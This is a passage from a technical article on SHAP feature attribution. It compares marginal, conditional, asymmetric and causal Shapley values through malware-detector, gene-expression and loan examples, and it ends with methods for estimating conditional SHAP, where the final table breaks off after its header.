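2. Any one of the features reveals the hidden factor, which determines the feature that the detector uses. So v(S) equals the prediction for every coalition S that contains at least one of them.
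3. Only the first feature to arrive changes v, and each feature comes first in 1/m of all orders.

Each score is therefore (f(x) − v(∅))/m. For example, if the average output is 0.4 and the prediction is 0.9, the total credit is 0.5. With m = 5, each feature scores 0.1, including the four that the detector ignores. Marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to the one feature the detector uses and 0 to the others.

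The share is exactly 1/m only if the detector uses nothing that interacts with the hidden factor. When the unplugged lamp example had two columns for the plug, each scored −1/6, slightly less in magnitude than half of the plug's original −3/8.

Equal shares are a mistake only if the analyst wants to know which feature the detector uses. If the analyst wants to know which facts indicate a high output, all five features are correct answers, and their total of 0.5 is the right credit for packing. But because each share is only 0.1, an unrelated feature with a score of 0.15 would rank above all five, although packing contributes more than three times as much. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) also describe how informative features can end up at the bottom of the ranking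 when many features are dependent.

### An unused feature whose score changes sign

A feature can get credit without revealing the hidden factor exactly. Suppose the detector's output g(B) depends only on feature B, and R is a second feature that it ignores. If R comes first, v changes from E[g(B)] to E[g(B) | R = r]. If R comes second, B is already fixed and v does not change. The conditional score of R is therefore

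φ_R = ½ · ( E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)] )

The sign depends on whether files with this value of R have a higher or lower average output than files in general, which can differ between datasets.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for files with high entropy and 0 for all others, and R indicates whether a file has a digital signature. Half of the files in each of two datasets have high entropy. The first dataset contains many signed commercial programs packed to protect their code, while most signed files in the second are ordinary system tools. The scores below are for a signed file with high entropy.

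| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files with high entropy | 80% | 20% |
| Conditional score of the signature | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Conditional score of entropy | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Marginal score of the signature | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal score of entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each sign is correct for its own dataset. But an analyst would be wrong to infer from the +0.15 that the detector treats signatures as suspicious, or that removing the signature would lower the output.

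Marginal scores can also change sign between datasets, but only for features that the model uses. If a detector with one feature gives a file an output of 0.5, that feature scores +0.1 on a dataset where the average output is 0.4 and −0.1 on one where the average is 0.6. Mohseni and colleagues are therefore right to ask analysts to state which data they used, whichever version of SHAP they choose. They also say that their correlation measurements verify the sign flip. The measurements show that the conditions for a flip are plausible, but they do not report a flip in a real detector.

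### Files assembled from parts of other files

In a malware dataset, marginal SHAP may combine one file's byte histogram with another's byte-entropy histogram. If the first histogram shows that a third of the bytes are zeros and the second shows that almost none are, no real file could produce both.

Mohseni and colleagues prove that mixed files follow a different distribution from real ones whenever the held features and the remaining features are dependent, because drawing the two parts from separate files makes them independent. They conclude that the scores reflect the detector's behaviour in regions it never learned, rather than malicious behaviour.

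The proof does not establish that much, because dependent features can still occur in every combination. If two fair bits agree in 60% of real cases, mixing lowers the agreement to 50%, but all four combinations occur among the real cases.

Impossible combinations of features do not necessarily distort a score. If the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's marginal score is its own term minus that term's average, however strongly the features are correlated. The mixed inputs distort scores when the model responds to the combination of features, for example by flagging inconsistent records. One could test whether this happens in a malware detector by replacing the mixed inputs with realistic ones and measuring how much the scores change, but the study does not make this comparison.

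A detector's behaviour on unusual files also matters more than a lender's behaviour on impossible loans, because attackers create unusual files on purpose. Aghakhani and colleagues inserted byte sequences common in benign software into malicious files that their classifier had detected. The modified files escaped detection and worked as before. To anticipate such attacks, an analyst needs to know how the detector responds to new combinations of features that an attacker could build into a file.

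### Redundant and synergistic groups

Mohseni and colleagues measured dependence between feature groups by calculating the mean absolute correlation between each pair of groups in the EMBER-2018 and BODMAS datasets. The byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the strings formed a cluster, which was more weakly correlated with the sections and headers. The cluster was stronger in BODMAS than in EMBER-2018.

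For EMBER-2024 they used interaction information, which compares what two groups A and B reveal about the label Y together and separately:

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

Here I stands for information in bits. The value is positive when the groups provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone (synergy), and negative when they repeat some of the same information (redundancy). The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were positive and involved data directories, headers, signatures and imports. For comparison, a label with two classes contains at most 1 bit.

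Mohseni and colleagues conclude from these results that redundancy undermines conditional SHAP and synergy undermines marginal SHAP. The claim about redundancy is reasonable, because correlated features share credit under conditional SHAP. The claim about synergy doesn't follow, as three small examples with fair bits show.

| Inputs and label | Correlation between inputs | Interaction information |
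|---|---|---|
| Two identical bits; the label equals either one | 1 | −1 bit |
| Two independent bits; the label is their XOR | 0 | +1 bit |
| Two independent bits; the label is their sum | 0 | +0.5 bits |

XOR is the standard example of synergy, according to *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012). The two inputs here are independent, so mixing values from different data rows creates no inputs outside the data distribution, and marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The sum in the last row has synergy without context dependence, since each bit adds 1 to the label whatever the other bit is.

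The structural groups in EMBER-2024 probably depend on each other, because they describe the layout of the same file, but 0.20 bits of synergy is not evidence of that. The study also does not show that EMBER-2024 differs from the older datasets in this respect, because it used a different measure for each. Absolute correlation cannot detect synergy. Interaction information can miss both synergy and redundancy because, as *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out, it gives only the difference between them, so two groups with a lot of each could score close to zero.

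### Adding copies to a detector

To test the 1/m formula, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. In the first test, they gave 20 features one copy each and computed attributions for a LightGBM detector. The combined score of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% the formula predicts. The copies had a combined score of 2.262.

Mohseni and colleagues then increased the number of copies to 100. If all the copies repeat the same feature, the 1/m formula predicts that it loses 80% of its credit with four copies and 99% with 100. With LightGBM, the loss stayed between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. They suggest that the trees used few of the extra copies, so the features behaved as if m were still about 2. With XGBoost, the mean loss was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit,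 while others occasionally gained some. The results were therefore close to the formula's prediction only with a single copy.

The experiment also seems to have used a detector retrained on the larger table, whereas the formula describes a fixed model that ignores the copies. Marginal SHAP gives such copies zero, and the definition of path-dependent SHAP in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* implies that it does too. Mohseni and colleagues do not name the version they used. If it was either of these, the copies could get credit only if the detector was retrained and its trees split on them. Their explanation of the results, which concerns how each program chooses among identical columns, also implies retraining.

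In that case the new detector did use the copies, and SHAP may have described it correctly. A tree-building program that picks at random among m identical columns would also leave the original with about 1/m of the credit. The 49.5% could therefore result from either dilution by conditional SHAP or a change in the model. As with the bank's two columns, unchanged accuracy does not show whether the model changed.

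Retraining would also help explain the erratic XGBoost results. *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*, by Chen, He and colleagues, explains that a random forest spreads importance about evenly over two perfectly correlated features because its trees are independent, while boosting tends to put it all on one. An original feature could then lose nearly all of its importance or none, depending on which of the two features XGBoost happened to use.

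*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a further effect that occurs when features are similar but not identical. Each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees, and those errors make it slightly more likely to choose the feature that the earlier trees already used. In experiments by Caraker and colleagues, trees ten levels deep split on the favoured feature about 2.2 times as often as on others in its group, even at a correlation of 0.3. This could affect the overlapping features of real files, but it gives the program no reason to prefer one exact copy of a column over another.

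### Scoring whole groups

If the number of copies should not matter, one option is to score them as a group. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features. In the example with m = 5, the group scores 0.5, and it would score the same with any other number of signs of packing. Grouping also makes the calculation much smaller, because the eight groups in the EMBER format have only 256 coalitions.

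A group's score does not always equal the sum of its members' scores. Jullum and colleagues prove that it does if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. The unplugged lamp with two plug columns does not meet the second condition, because the switch and the plug interact.

| Conditional method | Switch | Plug columns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 1/12 | −1/6 each |
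| Group score | 1/8 | −3/8 for the pair |
| Owen value | 1/8 | −3/16 each |

Grouping restores the scores that the switch and plug had before the duplication. The Owen value in the last row also scores single features. It divides the credit among the groups first and then within each group, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains with an example from fraud detection. Adding a copy of the plug therefore no longer changes the switch's score. Under conditional averaging, however, a copy that the model ignores still gets half of the plug's credit, whereas it would get none under marginal averaging.

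Grouping can also reduce the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. Features in the same group always come from the same file, so marginal SHAP no longer combines incompatible values within a group. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two versions give every group the same score if the groups are independent of each other.

The standard EMBER groups do not meet this condition. They sort features by type, and some of the strongest correlations are between features in different groups, such as the byte histogram and the strings. An analyst could merge the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the strings into one group, but that group would still be correlated with the sections and headers. Merging all the features would remove the correlations between groups, but it would leave only one score, the prediction minus the average prediction, which does not show which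 features mattered.

Whether an analyst needs scores for individual features or only for groups of them depends on the task. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 ordinary Windows 10 programs and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products. At least five of the six machine-learning products they examined flagged 553 of the programs as malicious. A high score for a group of packing-related features could alert an analyst to this kind of fault, even without showing which feature the detector used. The analyst would need scores for individual features to work out which bytes an attacker might change to escape detection.

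## Genes and disease markers with a known causal order

In a medical table, one input may cause another. For example, a gene can make the body produce a protein whose level appears in another column. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores whichever column is the cause, because they use only the model and the data. Two variants of SHAP also use the causal order. Asymmetric Shapley values restrict the orders in which features can join a coalition, while causal Shapley values change how the method draws values for the features outside the coalition.

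### The two formulas

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function v but ignore any order that puts an effect before its cause:

φ_i = Σ over orders π of  w(π) × ( v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) )

Here B is the set of features that come before i in the order π. The weight w(π) is 0 if an effect comes before one of its known causes in π, and all other orders have equal weight. The scores still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, because they do so in every order. However, two features that contribute equally to every coalition can now have different scores.

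The user can supply whatever causal knowledge they have. If a gene G affects a disease marker D and nothing is known about a third feature C, three of the six orders remain: GDC, GCD and CGD. Fewer orders can make the calculation much easier. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola prove in *Beyond Shapley* (2026) that when one feature causes all the others, which are otherwise independent, asymmetric values can be quick to compute for decision trees, while ordinary conditional values are intractable even for very simple models.

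Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and the ordinary Shapley formula, but change the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, rather than only overwriting the program's inputs as Janzing and colleagues do, so the effects of those features change too. To compute v(S), they hold the features in S at the instance's values and draw the others in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. The causes of a held feature keep their usual distribution, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

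### A gene and the protein it produces

Suppose x1 records whether a patient has a certain gene variant, and x2 records whether a blood test finds the protein that the variant produces. x2 always equals x1, and half of the patients have both the variant and the protein. The model's output is f = x2, which depends only on the test result. The patient whose prediction is being explained has both, so the instance is (1, 1).

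| Held at the instance's values | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional | v(S), causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with the bank's two home-ownership columns, marginal SHAP gives the whole 1/2 to the only input the model reads, here the protein, while conditional SHAP gives the gene and the protein 1/4 each. Asymmetric values use the same averages as conditional SHAP, but the gene always comes first, so the gene scores 1/2 and the protein scores 0.

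The causal values, like the conditional ones, are 1/4 each, because giving a patient the gene would produce the protein and so change the output as much as giving them the protein directly. The two sets of values would differ if the model used the gene instead of the protein, or if the gene did not cause the protein.

| Scores of x1, x2 | Gene causes protein, f = x2 | Gene causes protein, f = x1 | Hidden common cause, f = x2 |
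|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Causal | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |

If the model uses only the gene, giving a patient the protein does not change the output, so the protein's causal score is 0. If a hidden third factor causes both columns, changing one does not change the other, and the causal scores equal the marginal ones. Asymmetric values then equal the conditional scores, because neither column causes the other.

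The even split in the chain does not require an exact copy. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) use a chain in which the second variable is the first plus noise, and the model again reads only the second. Both variables score 0.25 under conditional and causal SHAP. They count the tie as a failure because the first variable affects the outcome only through the second, but they accept that which of the two should rank higher is a matter of convention. Heskes and colleagues partly answer this by splitting each causal score into a direct and an indirect effect. In the gene example, the gene's 1/4 is entirely indirect and the protein's is entirely direct.

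In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) points out that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of the asymmetric scores for the two opposite causal orders. Here (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) average to (1/4, 1/4). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if one reads conditional scores as causal effects.

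The choice between asymmetric and causal values is partly a matter of taste. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days had just over 6,000 predicted rentals and a temperature of about 13°C, which is cool for October and mild for December. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, in nearly the same way. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season, which affects the temperature, while causal values credited both. Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric values may suit a clear sequence of events, because people tend to blame the root cause.

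### A simulated gene score

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, a paper from March 2026, apply asymmetric values to medical prediction. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by how much a prediction improves when they add genes to the usual clinical variables. The improvement is often small, possibly because the clinical variables already reflect what the genes have done.

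Their simulation has a gene score G, a disease marker D, an outcome Y and two confounders, which here are simply other patient variables:

D = (2G + U + noise) / √6

Y = G + 2D² + A + noise

The gene score affects the outcome directly and through the marker. One confounder, A, is unrelated to the other inputs. The other, B, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.37 with the marker because they share the hidden factor U. (The paper calls the confounders C1 and C2 but seems to swap the labels between its formulas and its results.) Van de Wiel and colleagues fitted one model to the simulated data. It explained 88% of the total variation, and they divided this explained variation among the inputs in three ways.

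| Method | Gene score G | Disease marker D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Asymmetric | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The gene score's share rises from a sixth of the marker's share to nearly twice the marker's share, although the model and its predictions are the same in every row. With marginal values, the gene score's share includes only its direct effect. With asymmetric values, it also includes the part of the marker's effect that is predictable from the gene score, and the rest goes to the marker.

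The shares are close to those calculated exactly from the formulas. The exact shares are 0.09 for the gene score and 0.73 for the marker under marginal values, 0.24 and 0.55 under conditional values, and 0.46 and 0.31 under asymmetric values.

A simpler model shows where the credit goes. If the prediction is β1·G + β2·D, and D equals γ·G plus noise, the asymmetric scores are

- G: (β1 + β2·γ)·G
- D: β2·(D − γ·G)

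The gene's score is its total effect, direct and indirect, as in a standard mediation analysis. The marker gets credit only for its departure from the value the gene predicts.

### Relapse in colorectal cancer

van de Wiel and colleagues then studied 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a recorded event such as a relapse. The genetic inputs were the activity of 500 genes, an established molecular subtype, and a prediction of the tumour's stage from gene activity. The other inputs were the actual stage, gender, age and the side of the bowel. They trained a random forest on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169.

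The C-index, the measure of accuracy, is roughly the chance that the model correctly ranks two patients by how soon they relapse. Guessing gives 0.5, and the forest reached 0.754. It still reached 0.731 without the genetic inputs, so the usual test would suggest that genes hardly matter.

| Contribution to the C-index | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic inputs | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |

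Two other models showed the same shift. In a ridge regression, the score for the genetic inputs rose from 0.075 to 0.143, while the score for the stage fell from 0.118 to 0.058.

Much of the difference from the usual test comes from sharing credit among correlated inputs, since the genetic inputs already get 0.130 under conditional values. Nearly all of the further increase goes to the subtype and the predicted stage, while the 500 gene activities rise only from 0.076 to 0.082.

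The analysis assumes that genes come first, so the increase cannot confirm that they do. The assumption is open to doubt here because this dataset records gene activity, which, unlike inherited genes, can change as a tumour advances. If it does, some of the influence runs from stage to gene activity. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores causally without further assumptions.

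### Inputs tied by a rule

Sometimes an exact rule connects two columns, for example when a bank derives an applicant's life stage from their age. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, a method from August 2026, look for such rules in the database and allow SHAP to use only inputs that obey them:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | the completed input obeys every rule ]

In the paper's example, a bank rejects a 35-year-old. Ordinary SHAP holds the age at 35 and takes the life stage from other applicants, which produces 35-year-olds labelled "older". Life stage gets the highest score, 0.23. RelShap gives it 0 and ranks age first, because life stage adds nothing once age is fixed. The paper acknowledges that the zero is not guaranteed, since life stage can still narrow down the possible ages and change the average if it is fixed first.

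RelShap neither requires nor imposes a causal order. In the gene and protein example, each column determines the other, so RelShap gives each 1/4, as conditional SHAP does. When columns are correlated but no rule connects them, RelShap by default mixes values from different applicants, as marginal SHAP does.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model that checks whether an applicant is over 50 and adds a penalty if the life stage contradicts the age. No real applicant triggers the penalty, but 31.8% of the coalitions in ordinary SHAP contained such a contradiction, compared with 4.8% for an estimated conditional SHAP, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and none for RelShap. As the penalty grew, ordinary SHAP shifted credit to life stage. The penalty could not affect RelShap's attributions because none of its coalitions contained the contradiction needed to trigger it.

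The paper also reports that RelShap always gave age the larger score, which is harder to explain. By the method's definition, the two should tie for young applicants, because knowing that an applicant is "young" rules out an age over 50 just as well as knowing the exact age. The result may depend on how the comparison broke ties.

On nine other datasets, ordinary methods broke at least one rule in 64% to 74% of coalitions on average. But a rule that RelShap finds in the data may be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules from small tables would carry over into the explanations, and they ask users to check the list of rules.

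An optional mode that traces rows back to the original tables has a similar weakness. In the example, holding the rejected applicant's age at 35 also fixes their employment and total transactions, but only because no one else in the table is 35. Age then gets credit for the whole prediction whenever it comes first.

### When the order is wrong or unknown

If the protein switched on the gene, the correct asymmetric and causal scores for f = x2 would both be 0 for the gene and 1/2 for the protein. The asymmetric scores above are the reverse of this, and the causal scores above are 1/4 each. No one could detect the wrong direction from the data, because both directions produce the same table of patients. In the gene simulation, putting the marker first would assign about 0.02 of the explained variation to the gene score and 0.79 to the marker.

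Asymmetric values can move credit even if the inputs are independent. Heskes and colleagues give the XOR function as an example. Declaring that x1 comes before x2 changes the scores at (1, 0) from 1/4 each to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, although x1 has no influence on x2. For the lamp that is switched on but unplugged, putting the plug first lowers the switch's score from 1/8 to 0, while putting the switch first raises it to 1/4. Causal values stay the same in both examples, so they still give the useless switch 1/8, and knowing the causes of the inputs does not help with interaction between them.

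Causal Shapley values need more information than asymmetric ones. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both, and it accepts a partial causal order, in which some features are grouped with no order among them. For causal values, the user must also state whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within each group. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values partly because doctors often cannot answer that question. *Asymmetric Shapley values* recommends that an expert check any causal information, since a wrong order would cancel the benefit. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) says that its method, a close relative of causal Shapley values, is sensitive to mistakes in the causal graph.

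Even a user who knows the causal order has to decide how to use it. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which gender influenced the choice of department. To look for discrimination, they reversed the causal order and put department first, so that gender got credit only for differences in admission that department did not explain. Gender scored about 0 when men were admitted more often only because more women had applied to the competitive department. It scored higher when unreported referrals also favoured men. Putting gender first would have addressed a different question, because gender would also have got credit for its influence through the choice of department.

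For a network that predicted income from census data, the causal order put sex, age, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The asymmetric score depends on both the network and how sex relates to marriage and work in the population, so sex could get a different score for the same network in another country.

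Problems also arise when an input is an effect of the outcome, as many disease markers are. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), diabetes and a large breakfast both raise a patient's blood glucose. A good model lowers its estimate of diabetes after a large breakfast, because the meal explains a high reading. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues therefore give a large breakfast a negative score. This score describes the model correctly, but it could suggest that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

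Martin and Haufe propose scores that explain the disease instead of the model. They replace the change in v with

E[Y | X_i, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

where Y is the outcome itself. They observe the feature under study and intervene on the others. Breakfast then scores 0, because setting the glucose level by hand removes its connection with both the meal and the disease. This method also needs the causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge to draw, and someone checking the model would not learn from the 0 that the model uses breakfast.

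## Estimating conditional SHAP from real data

In the small examples, the distribution of the inputs is known exactly, so an analyst can calculate every conditional average. With real data the distribution is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate the averages. A model with n features has 2^n coalitions, and only the values of the empty and full coalitions are easy to get. With 14 features, that leaves 16,382 averages to estimate for every instance.

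Real tables contain few rows that match the instance on every feature in S. Chen and colleagues' survey of Shapley algorithms gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which may be unique to the person whose prediction is being explained. Accepting similar values helps, but only when S is small. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and independent features, and 10% of the rows count as similar on any one feature. If S has three features, about ten rows are similar on all three. If it has five, the expected number is 0.1.

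This difficulty is one reason why marginal SHAP is so common. The shapr package estimates conditional values instead, as *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes. (Good estimates do not settle whether conditional SHAP is the right target, and even perfect ones leave the switch of the unplugged lamp at 1/8.)

### Sampling from an estimated distribution

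One way to estimate v(S) is to generate K plausible sets of values for the remaining features and average the model's outputs:

v(S) ≈ (1/K) · Σ over k of f(x_S, x_rest^(k))

The methods differ in how they generate the values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several. The simplest assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, and estimates its means μ and covariances Σ from the training data. Given the held values, the remaining features are then also normal, with mean

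μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

Suppose loans average £100,000, monthly repayments average £500, and repayments rise by an average of £5 for each extra £1,000 borrowed. For a £200,000 loan, the method draws repayments from a bell curve centred on £1,000. It needs only one set of means and covariances for all coalitions, but it can't handle categorical features, and it assumes the relationships between features are linear.

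If the individual features are far from normally distributed, one can use the Gaussian copula method, which converts each feature to a normal scale, samples there and converts the samples back. This method handles skewed features, but *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) calls it quite restrictive in the kinds of dependence it can capture, and instead builds the joint distribution from more flexible pairwise pieces.

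Aas and colleagues' empirical method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It weights each training row by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the row's distance from the instance on the held features and σ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives noisy averages because it relies on a few close rows, while a very wide one weights all rows equally, which reduces the method to marginal SHAP. In their experiments, the empirical method worked very well for coalitions of up to about three features but did worse than the Gaussian methods for larger ones, so they also tried combining the two, with the empirical method for small coalitions and a Gaussian method for the rest.

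Trees can handle numerical and categorical features together. *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) fits a separate conditional inference tree for every coalition to predict the remaining features from the held ones. The tree uses significance tests to choose which held feature to split on. To estimate v(S), the method finds the leaf that contains the instance and draws the remaining features from the training rows in that leaf. For a £200,000 loan, the leaf might contain all loans between £150,000 and £250,000.

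If the tests detect no relation, the tree has only one leaf, and the method samples from the whole table, as marginal SHAP does. This is correct when the features are independent. But in a small table, the tests can miss a real relation, and the scores will then be closer to marginal SHAP scores than they should be.

### Fitting a regression for each coalition

The other route trains a regression model to predict the black box's output from only the features in S, without drawing samples. The model's prediction for the instance estimates v(S), because the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error among all predictions of f(X) that use only those features. For a coalition that contains only the loan amount, the regression learns the average predicted risk for each loan amount.

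For the drug survey, Frye and colleagues also trained a separate model for each subset of inputs, 1,024 forests in all, but they trained them on the true answers rather than the original model's outputs. Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to explain the original model with such separately trained ones. Their objection is weaker when the regressions learn the original model's outputs.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared sampling with regression. With eight features, 250 instances to explain and 250 samples per coalition, sampling required 15,875,000 model runs, while regression required only 1,000, one for each training row. In one experiment, the Gaussian sampling method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain the 250 instances. The most accurate regression method took under two minutes to train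 and then half a second to explain them all.

Training can be the bottleneck, since n features need 2^n − 2 regressions. A single "surrogate" regression can cover all the coalitions if its input also lists the missing features. But training it on every row with every possible set of missing features turns 1,000 rows into 254,000 for eight features and 65.5 million for 16.

No method was the most accurate in every simulation. The simulated features were normally distributed, and the Gaussian method was usually the most accurate when they were correlated. Separate linear regressions did best when the model was linear but poorly when it had interactions. With only 100 training rows, marginal sampling became more accurate relative to the other methods because they had too little data to learn the dependence. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a flexible sampling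 method, such as the trees, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

### From an estimation error to an attribution error

The model f = x1 shows how a wrong average affects the scores. As in Gevaert and Saeys's example, let x1 and x2 be standard normal inputs with correlation c. Then v(∅) = 0, and v = x1 for both coalitions that contain x1. If only x2 is held, the Gaussian formula gives v = c·x2. The conditional scores are therefore

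x1: ½·x1 + ½·(x1 − c·x2) = x1 − c·x2/2

x2: ½·c·x2 + ½·0 = c·x2/2

At the instance (1, 1), the estimate of c determines the split.

| Value of c in the calculation | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the true value) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 (an underestimate) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0 (marginal SHAP) | 1 | 0 |

With the estimate of 0.6, v is off by 0.3 for one coalition, and the two scores are off by 0.15 in opposite directions. They still add up to 1, so checking that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average will not reveal the error. The errors also cancel with more features. If v(S) is too high by e, the features in S together gain e divided by the number of coalitions the same size as S, and the features outside S together lose the same amount.

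An underestimate like this can occur even with a large sample. In this example, the empirical method with a kernel of width σ replaces c with c/(1 + σ²), however many rows it has, because rows with an average x2 outnumber rows with a high one. A width of about 0.71 standard deviations turns 0.9 into 0.6. Aas and colleagues' fixed width of 0.1 would give 0.89, which is close enough, but it leaves few usable rows when several features are held fixed.

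The Gaussian method instead fails when the inputs don't have the shape of distribution it assumes. Suppose x1 = x2² − 1, so that x2 determines x1 exactly. Their correlation is zero, because high and low values of x2 both go with a high x1. At x2 = 2 the model's output is 3, and the correct conditional scores are 1.5 each. The Gaussian method treats the inputs as independent and gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 0. More data wouldn't fix this, because the true correlation is zero, but a flexible regression could learn the curve.

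### One pretrained model for every coalition

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026), Olsen and Christensen tried to avoid training thousands of regressions by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Like TabICLv2, TabPFN predicts the labels of new rows from a table of labelled examples, without further training.

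For each coalition S, Olsen and Christensen kept only the columns in S, used the black box's outputs as labels, and gave TabPFN this table and the instances to explain. TabPFN's predictions are estimates of v(S). They used the same network for every coalition and changed only the table.

They also tried giving TabPFN the full table as examples and marking the features outside S as missing in the new rows. This did very badly, probably because the synthetic tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with the same columns missing helped a lot, but the longer tables slowed the network. On the continuous Abalone data, the best version of this approach took over an hour and was still slightly less accurate than the simple method, which took two minutes.

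The simulation reused a difficult case from the 2023 comparison, in which the model has nonlinear effects and interactions, the eight features are normally distributed, and the true scores can be calculated. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. The Gaussian methods were more accurate, but they correctly assumed normally distributed features, and their accuracy dropped notably when the features followed a different distribution. By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using one prediction instead barely reduced accuracy and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

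Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over all coalitions and test cases. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate would not reach zero, because the features in S do not fully determine the prediction. This unavoidable error is the same for every method, so the differences between the methods' errors are more informative than the ratios.

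| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Marginal sampling | Best TabPFN result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | projection pursuit regression | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | projection pursuit regression | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes | 10 | partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
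| Adult | 14 | CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.041 | 0.029 | about 0.027 |

TabPFN's clearest success was on Abalone, whose continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89. On the version with all features, TabPFN took four minutes and the best competing method, a generative neural network, took almost 12 hours. These times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the competing methods ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN's advantage on Diabetes was negligible. It scored 0.125 in 12 minutes, while separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds.

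TabPFN lost on Wine and Adult, where the models being explained consist of trees and their outputs change in jumps, which tree-based regressions can imitate better. The abstract describes TabPFN as only marginally worse where it loses, which is fair for Adult but not for Wine. On Adult, TabPFN took three days against 35, and a single-prediction version matched its score of 0.029 in 11 hours. On Wine, the default version scored between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as ignoring the dependence. The 0.129 came from a version with extra training on real tables, which may have included some of the test datasets, though Olsen and Christensen expect this to have had little effect. The random forest regressions reached 0.071 on Wine but took over nine hours, against half an hour for TabPFN.

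TabPFN reduces the computation needed for each average, but not the number of averages. The study evaluated all 2^n coalitions, so it stopped at 14 features. Tables with more features would also need a method that samples coalitions, which adds sampling error.

### Repeated runs on the same model

Methods that rely on random draws can give different scores between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this changes the top of the feature ranking. Most of their experiments used marginal SHAP, but one compared it with conditional SHAP on a Diabetes dataset (not the one Olsen and Christensen used) with 79 test cases and eight features. They trained two neural networks, kept them fixed, and explained every case five times with each method. Five runs make ten pairs per case, or 790 comparisons for each network and method.

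| Network | Method | Same three top features | Different top feature |
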